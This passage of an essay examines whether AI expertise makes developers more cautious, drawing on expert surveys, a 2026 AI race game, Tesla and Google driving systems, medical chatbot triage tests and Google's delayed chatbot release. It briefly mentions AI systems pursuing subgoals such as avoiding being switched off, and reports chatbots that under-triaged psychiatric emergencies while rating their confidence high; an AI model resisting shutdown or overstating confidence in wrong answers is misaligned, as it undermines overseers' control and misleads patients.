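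Specialists may have been optimistic about AI before they became experts, since people who expect little good from it are less likely to make a career of it. Their employers may also influence their views. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. But among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share was the same in academia and industry.

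Few surveys ask specialists what they do or which practices they would allow. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 practitioners, drawn from academia and industry, and 212 members of the public, with most respondents in Europe. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners have a conflict of interest, because faster development can improve their pay and careers. Among respondents who used AI at work, 55% of practitioners did so without their employer's endorsement, compared with 43% of the public. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, but practitioners were less restrained on both measures.

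### Knowing how AI works and how it could fail

Building AI systems and studying their dangers require different expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on how well they knew concepts from machine learning and AI safety research. All of them knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off.

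Experts who knew this concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Of the experts who knew it well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

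People who knew more about safety research were therefore more concerned, while those with more technical knowledge were, if anything, slightly less concerned. This is a problem for the claim, because developers gain experience mainly by building and running systems. It's also unclear whether learning about the dangers makes people worry or worried people choose to learn about them. Field randomly gave each participant one of four articles, including a news story that did not mention extreme risks, and found no clear effect on their views, though reading one article is a poor substitute for years of study. The sample was also weak, since only about 10% of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

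### How experience can make a warning look normal

People can also learn from experience to accept signs of danger, as engineers did before the loss of *Challenger*. Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, used NASA's records and interviews to reconstruct how this happened. The design allowed for no erosion of the booster seals, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, ran tests, calculated that the seals had a margin of safety and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later damage then looked normal. When it exceeded what they had seen before, they explained it and widened the limits of what they would accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

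Vaughan found that engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's procedures before the Challenger disaster, contrary to the more familiar account that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. They used their expertise to produce the tests and calculations that made each launch look reasonable, whereas a newcomer might have stopped at the first sign of damage. But experts also gave the final warning. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Several of those managers were engineers too, so technical knowledge alone does not explain who wanted to wait.

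### Experienced bidders and confident newcomers

Laboratory auctions offer a cleaner test of experience, because researchers know what the prize is worth and can see whether practice stops bidders from overpaying, an error called the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, studied people who had already taken part in such auctions. In groups of three or four, they made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts for rational bidders. In groups of six or seven, they lost money on average. They had learned to cope with a few rivals, but not to bid more cautiously as the number grew. To avoid the unilateralist's curse, developers would likewise need to become more cautious as their number grows.

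Experience may also fail to carry over to a new setting. Harrison and List (2008), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, tested sports card dealers, who judge uncertain values for a living. The dealers avoided the winner's curse when bidding in their usual role but not in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a carmaker with decades of experience in brakes and engines may be a novice at judging driving software.

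Confidence can bring people into a market even when they know how crowded it is. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo asked players whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of successful firms. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and each of the others lost $10, so entrants lost money as a group if more than five failed. In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others skill at puzzles or trivia did. More players entered when skill counted, and the most entered when they had volunteered knowing that it would. These volunteers seemed to forget that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good. The people who go first may therefore be the most confident rather than the least skilled, and too many people can still enter a market full of experts.

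### The 2026 race experiment

None of these experiments involves a choice between speed and safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game around that choice. They recruited members of the public online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. The game required no knowledge of AI, so it tests the effects of competition and temperament rather than expertise. It worked as follows:

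1. Two players act as rival companies. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and then see what the other chose.
2. Safe development moves a player forward one step and Unsafe development 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average.
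4. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
5. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The maximum is the same for both players.

The table shows what one player would earn on average in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules.

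| What the players do in every round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| This player chooses Unsafe, the rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| This player chooses Safe, the rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%, and their choice of gamble did not predict their Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a version with a maximum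 risk of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

The rules may explain part of this. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chooses Safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so it earns 99.4 on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Copying a rival who always chooses Unsafe also earns slightly more than staying Safe, even at the highest risk.

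The researchers had not predicted the remaining findings, which come from exploratory analysis, so these need confirmation in a new experiment. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. In a simple model, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs of players, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

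The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant only in a model that included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without them). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Temperament may still matter. Players who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, which could reflect a trait that the gambles did not measure.

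Research on professionals offers some independent support for the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that competitive weightlifters, despite long experience of competing, took the greatest risks when they were just behind the leaders.

### If position matters more than temperament

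If a developer's position in the race affects its caution more than its temperament does, the same company might test patiently while it leads and cut corners once a rival catches up. Reducing the reward for coming first would then encourage more caution than replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one. Researchers could separate the effect of position from that of expertise by following one company as its position changes, or by comparing experts who lead with experts who trail.

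If players copy their opponent's last move, either risky or cautious norms can spread. One Unsafe choice can lead to more, regardless of how much the player who made it knows. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who adopt whichever strategy earns more. When the maximum risk was 10%, choosing Unsafe every time did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. A careful first move can therefore set the pattern if the developer itself faces enough danger. In the game, though, each player saw what the other had done, and a setback hurt only the player who had it. Real developers often cannot tell whether a rival has skipped a test, and much of the harm may fall on the public.

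### From people to companies

An employee's worry may have little effect on what a company releases. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But when asked whether companies would release models that could do such research, the researchers talked mainly about commercial reasons. In ten interviews, they said that the need for revenue and investment would push companies to release such models.

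The reasons they gave for keeping such models private were mostly commercial too. Keeping an advantage over competitors came up in twelve interviews and scarce computing power in ten, while security or the spread of dangerous abilities came up in only six. A company could therefore deploy less than its rivals for reasons other than caution.

Company leaders who worry about AI don't necessarily show restraint either. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Altman, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25%, and their companies have continued to develop AI. Tan noted that all three have justified moving fast by citing the danger of a worse developer getting there first.

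Companies can also be more careful than the people in them. In laboratory auctions for contracts, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) found that experienced construction executives bid too low, much as students did. Yet their companies made money from real contracts. Dyer and Kagel (1996) traced part of the difference to industry practices, such as letting a contractor withdraw a bid that contained a mistake. Surveys and games that test people one at a time would miss such safeguards.

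## Decisions to hold back in driving and medicine

In driving, Google had to decide what to do when its own tests revealed a danger, and it has faced a similar decision in medicine. Both times, another company put a similar product on the market. These cases can show how companies act on such findings, which surveys and games cannot. Two pairs of companies reveal little about how often experts hold back, and because Google is the more careful company in both, the pattern may have more to do with Google than with expertise. But the records are detailed enough to weigh caution against other possible motives.

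### Google's AutoPilot trial

In 2013, four years after its self-driving project began, Google lent cars with a motorway driving system called AutoPilot to a handful of employees with long commutes. John Krafcik, who later ran the project's successor, Waymo, explained the rules in a 2019 speech, which Jalopnik covered in *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. The employees could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert and watch the road. Google filmed them and would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

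While their cars travelled at up to 56 mph, drivers in Google's autopilot trial texted, put on makeup and used a laptop, and at least one fell asleep. Google ended the trial after a few weeks. According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), the company decided within a couple of days of the nap to work only on cars that never need a human to take over. Krafcik said drivers found it hard to take control because they had "lost contextual awareness". He did not expect better technology to help, because people trust a driver assistance system more as it improves.

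This was restraint in the full sense, because Google had a working system, had planned to sell it as a quick way into the market, and dropped the plan after filming the danger. Its motives are less certain. Krafcik joined only in 2015, after the decision, and by the time he told the story publicly, Waymo was running a trial taxi service. Evidence that people cannot supervise a car was also good advertising for Waymo's driverless technology.

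Expertise played a smaller part in Google's decision than the story suggests. After four years of engineering, Google was still willing to sell AutoPilot, and it changed its mind only after a few weeks of filming drivers. A newcomer could have run the same trial with cameras and some volunteers, provided its system was good enough for drivers to relax in. Rivals could not learn from the videos until Google showed them publicly in October 2017, two years after Tesla began selling its own Autopilot.

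### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot also relies on an attentive driver, but its early check on attention was weak. In older Teslas, a driver could jam an orange into the steering wheel and the car would register it as a hand. Tesla addressed this in later models. InsideEVs recalled that the trick was already widely discussed in 2018.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Autopilot for nearly three years and examined 956 crashes. It found three patterns in 467 of them, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*:

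- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road because conditions were slippery.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was a poor match for Autopilot, which allowed drivers so much freedom. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These findings show how people crashed with Autopilot, but not whether they crashed more often than they would have without it. Establishing that would require comparing crashes per mile driven.

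In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to update their software. NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2024 to check whether the update worked, noting that Tesla had accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Quartz reported that cars with the update had continued to crash. More cars now have driver assistance than Tesla recalled, since Tesla has kept selling cars with it and other carmakers offer similar systems.

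A jury has also held Tesla partly responsible for a death. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general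 argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had misled customers and broken state law by marketing its cars with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

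### Why Tesla went ahead

Inexperience might explain why Tesla launched Autopilot in 2015, but not why the recall came only at the end of 2023. By 2018 people had died in Autopilot crashes, and the tricks drivers used to fool the steering wheel check were public knowledge. Inexperience explains the marketing even less well. According to Electrek (2026), the California judge wrote that Tesla's choice of name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

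The two companies also had different businesses. Tesla sells cars, and Autopilot made them more attractive to buyers. Google had no car on sale in 2013 and earned most of its money from advertising. Its caution was probably sincere, but it gave up little income by cancelling AutoPilot. A carmaker that had seen the same videos might have kept the product and added a camera to watch the driver.

Google had little success in persuading others, though Waymo argued publicly against cars that hand control back to a person. The recall and the California ruling changed Tesla's warnings and advertising, but Tesla still sells a system that depends on a driver to take over.

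### AMIE's slow route to patients

Google's medical system AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Google first tested it in simulated consultations with actors playing patients, where it did about as well as primary care doctors and sometimes better. It then tried AMIE on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how the study worked:

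1. Each of 100 patients had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment.
2. A doctor watched every conversation live. The doctor had to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.
3. Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors AMIE had made.
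4. The clinician who saw the patient at the appointment received a transcript and a summary.
5. Eight weeks later, researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records. Evaluators also compared the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinicians without knowing which were which.

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation with AMIE. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Evaluators rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans as similar in overall quality, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

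A hundred conversations without an interruption is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. If 3% of conversations needed one, a run of 100 without any would still happen about one time in twenty. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. It therefore provides little evidence about the patients for whom bad advice would be most dangerous.

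Google has continued to add tests. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a US trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, subject to ethics approval. The trial would compare AMIE's approach with standard care, which the Boston study could not do because it had no control group. In August 2026 Google reported good results from simulated video consultations with actors, but Palepu (2026) wrote in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* that AMIE "remains a research system".

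### The launch of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI moved faster. On 7 January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company began with a small group of users and a waiting list, and planned to open the service to everyone "in the coming weeks".

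News reports and researchers have often wrongly attributed 40 million daily users to ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the New York hospital group, does the same. The figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and it counts everyone who asks ordinary ChatGPT a question about healthcare, including insurance, on a given day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported it on 5 January, two days before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health.

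### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January, within days of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They described 30 medical cases twice, once with measurements such as blood tests and once without, to make 60 vignettes. They tested each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses.

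For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had agreed on the right answers, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring options. Where only the emergency department was right, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care 52% of the time. It also told 65% of patients who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor.

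The 52% comes from 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). In one asthma vignette, the patient had low oxygen and other signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

After referees questioned how few emergencies the test covered, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of these responses right. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate was 17%. One referee wrote in the peer review file that the test was smaller than it looked, because changing details such as race hardly affected the answers. The original 64 emergency responses are therefore closer to four separate tests repeated 16 times each.

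The researchers also checked whether a suicide crisis message appeared when it should. In one scenario, where a patient had thought of a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. The full results look erratic, although Mount Sinai called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The message appeared in 17% of responses where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, 24% where the thoughts were active but the patient had not identified a method, and 6% where the thoughts were passive. The failure is serious whether the alerts were erratic or inverted, because laboratory results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line.

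Users also cannot rely on a chatbot to indicate when its answer may be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and, when asked to rate their confidence, gave a high rating every time.

### Did the format cause the failures?

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". ChatGPT Health normally holds a conversation and can ask questions, but the researchers told it to answer at once from a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in the study that their descriptions were clear and complete, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the less complete messages that real patients write.

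A British trial with 1,298 participants gives some support to that argument. Researchers gave three chatbots ten detailed medical scenarios, and the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions. When members of the public described the same scenarios in their own conversations, the figure fell to 34%, according to Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. People often left out information that the chatbot needed. Participants with a chatbot did no better than those who mostly used a search engine.

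*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the Mount Sinai vignettes. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health. They used one version of each vignette and changed the wording and the form of the answer.

| System and format | Emergency cases | Under-triaged |
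|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, original format | Asthma | 28 of 32 |
| ChatGPT Health, original format | Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| ChatGPT Health, original format | Four classic emergencies | 0 of 128 |
| Six general models, original format | Asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | 17% |
| Six general models, patient's wording, free answer | Asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | 50% |
| Six general models, patient's wording, one letter | Asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | 21% |

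The format did matter, as OpenAI said, but free answers scored worse than forced ones. In every free answer scored as a miss, the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day, often adding to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or a symptom returned. The scoring treated this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A real patient could have checked the reading and written back, which neither test allowed.

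The retest doesn't clear ChatGPT Health either. When the asthma vignette included measurements, the six general models recommended the emergency department in all 12 attempts with the original format, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16. The version without measurements is more debatable, because a doctor who reviewed the retest did not agree that it required an emergency visit. Together, the two studies suggest that ChatGPT Health judged asthma poorly in January 2026, but that 52% is a poor estimate of how often it missed emergencies.

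OpenAI has changed the models since then. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a panel of doctors rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by other doctors, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and did not track what happened to patients.

### Expertise or judgement?

More than 260 doctors worked with OpenAI for two years before the launch and commented on model answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI's own health test, HealthBench, covers emergency referrals. Google had a different kind of experience, because doctors in the Boston study watched live as real patients used AMIE. This difference matters because, as the British trial suggests, a chatbot can do well on written cases but badly with the people who use it.

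OpenAI also showed more restraint than its launch announcement suggested. After the Mount Sinai study, a spokesperson told Medical Economics that only a limited number of users had access and that the company was still working on safety and reliability. The full US release came on 23 July, more than six months after the launch. Doctors had tested the new version extensively, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

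But the waiting list protected few people. Those with early access still had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, and everyone else could already ask the ordinary chatbot the same questions. More than 230 million people a week were doing so in January. From OpenAI's position, holding back ChatGPT Health would have left all those people with the ordinary chatbot. Google compared AMIE with a doctor, while OpenAI could compare ChatGPT Health with what its users were already doing. That difference in judgement explains the two decisions better than a gap in expertise does.

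AMIE presents possible diagnoses, whereas OpenAI says its service doesn't diagnose, and this difference matters under medical device rules. Google may therefore have had legal reasons to wait that did not apply to OpenAI, or OpenAI may have chosen its wording to avoid those rules.

### What delay costs patients

Waiting to deploy a chatbot harms people if the chatbot is better than the help they would otherwise get. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But 63% of the week falls outside those hours, or 73% if clinics close at weekends, so the figure may reflect people asking about their health at all times of day rather than unmet need.

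OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. For someone there at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing. Yet these messages are fewer than one in a thousand of the billions of health messages ChatGPT receives worldwide each week, so they cannot justify the whole launch. The count leaves out other countries, which have their own shortages of doctors.

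OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost some of her vision, went to hospital after ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and recovered most of her sight. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's medical advice had nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The British trial is better evidence than either story, and found no advantage over a search engine. Patients without a doctor would lose little by waiting if that still held for newer models, but if AMIE does match primary care doctors, they may be losing a good deal while Google tests it.

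### Google's other health answers

Google has not held all its products to the standard it set for AMIE. The version of AMIE in the Boston study ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with special instructions and a structured conversation but no additional medical training. Google offered the same model to the public as a general chatbot. People at home could describe the same symptoms to it without the supervision patients had in the study, where a doctor watched every message.

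Later Gemini models are similar to ChatGPT Health in both accuracy and availability. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, both Gemini models gave an acceptable answer to about 81% of the Mount Sinai vignettes in their original format, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health. Google has also tested a symptom checker through Fitbit Labs, its experimental programme for Fitbit users. Schaekermann and Chen say such experiments help Google learn how people assess symptoms at home, but they do not mention any live supervision by doctors.

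The same company, with the same medical researchers, therefore withheld a system it presented as a diagnostic tool but released general models that answer many of the same questions. Expertise cannot explain that difference. More likely explanations are the legal and reputational risks of a product with a medical purpose, and the commercial cost of a general chatbot refusing health questions that its rivals answer.

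## Decisions to hold back frontier models

Google was also slow to release chatbots, and that delay had larger consequences than its caution over cars or diagnosis. It publicly described a working chatbot in 2020, but OpenAI reached the public first, with ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back models, so the evidence from frontier AI does not come from Google alone.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

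The chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer. His team called it Meena and wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI gave researchers a version but at first kept the model from the public, in case people used it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Google's leaders refused to release Meena. Nemade, the product manager, said they refused because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

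Noam Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He had helped invent the transformer, the network design used by ChatGPT and its rivals. He and De Freitas wanted to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and to offer a public demonstration. Executives allowed experiments with Assistant but refused the demonstration. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but didn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

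Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. By then Blake Lemoine, one of its engineers, had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and he later said the resulting controversy deterred Google from releasing it. Google fired him and said his concerns had no merit. In August 2022 it let the public try LaMDA in its AI Test Kitchen app, but only in structured scenarios, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* describes.

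Some experts inside Google favored release, while others warned of the risks. Shazeer and De Freitas, who knew LaMDA as well as anyone, wanted it released. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's Ethical AI team until late 2020, had written a paper about the risks of such models. This fits Field's survey, in which concern was associated with knowledge of safety research but not with technical knowledge. Neither group made the decision about release. Gebru said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that people who warned of harms never had any power at Google: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

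Other leading Google researchers left to start companies such as Cohere, Adept and Inflection. An expert developer that holds back can therefore lose its experts to developers that don't. Character.AI, for example, was new in 2021, but one of its founders had helped invent the technology. The formal models don't account for this movement of experts because they treat each developer's skill as fixed.

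### Safety, reputation or search

About two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022). In a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He also mentioned bias, toxicity and chatbots that make things up when unsure. False or hateful answers from LaMDA might make people trust Google's search results less.

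In April 2026, on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, Pichai put more weight on the state of the product. He described LaMDA as an early version of ChatGPT, but said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not possibly have released it then. Google had not yet fully trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. He added that Google's work on search may have given the company a higher bar for quality.

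On that account, Google delayed LaMDA partly because it was unfinished, not only out of restraint. Pichai also thought Google might have missed a signal that OpenAI could see through its work with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Successive models were improving more noticeably at writing code than at conversation. A company may delay a product because it underestimates it rather than out of caution.

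Google also had a business to protect. Its parent company, Alphabet, had nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for adverts than a page of links, and could make Google more liable if the answer is harmful or plagiarised. Gebru thought Google was slow because it had no business reason strong enough to risk its reputation.

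These motives overlap, since a false answer can harm both the user and the company's reputation. Google's next steps help to separate them, because ChatGPT's launch transformed Google's commercial position but did not make LaMDA less toxic.

### What ChatGPT did to Google's timetable

Google changed course within weeks:

- **Mid-December 2022:** Pichai and Dean tell staff that Google has to be conservative.
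- **About a week later:** Google is reassigning teams to develop and release AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*.
- **January 2023:** News reports describe a "code red" at Google over launching AI products, and a proposed "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.
- **6 February 2023:** Google announces Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. It opens Bard to selected testers and plans a public release within weeks, as Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported.

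Google turned down proposals for a public chatbot for about two years, then announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Reputation and competition explain the timing better than toxicity does, because if toxicity had been the only obstacle, the date would have depended on progress in training, whatever OpenAI did. ChatGPT showed that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, and it made waiting dangerous for Google's search business.

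The dates have other possible explanations. Lemoine said Google had already planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, and Pichai says his staff were working out how to release it. Moving more people onto the project may also have made it safer sooner. But Nemade told Kantrowitz that Google would have held the technology back if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. Nemade was closer to the project than most outside critics, but he had stopped working on it in 2020.

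Google kept some of its caution by starting with testers. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine the same month, and soon limited the length of conversations because some answers were disturbing. Both companies' early demonstrations contained factual errors.

ChatGPT's launch therefore changed the timing of Google's chatbot release and, on this evidence, how many mistakes Google would accept. Meta also faced pressure, and its employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, expected companies to sideline their internal critics as they tried to catch up with OpenAI.

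However, going first was not enough to change the industry. Meta released its chatbot Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". If a user asked about religion, for example, it changed the subject. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days of criticism. Cautious and careless launches can both fail, so rivals seem to have followed the product that people liked rather than the one that came first.

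According to Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, OpenAI also had the advantage of two years spent collecting feedback from users of its released models and training on it, though its technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Pichai said LaMDA had not fully had this kind of training on user feedback. Google had more research experience, but OpenAI had learned from deployment how to make a model people wanted to use. Deployment itself builds experience, and this reverse causation complicates any comparison of the two.

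Google regained its technical position after a late start, but it did so by releasing chatbots to the public, as its rivals had. Pichai admits that Google trailed in frontier models for a time, and thinks outsiders noticed the recovery with Gemini 2.5.

### Why Anthropic kept the first Claude back

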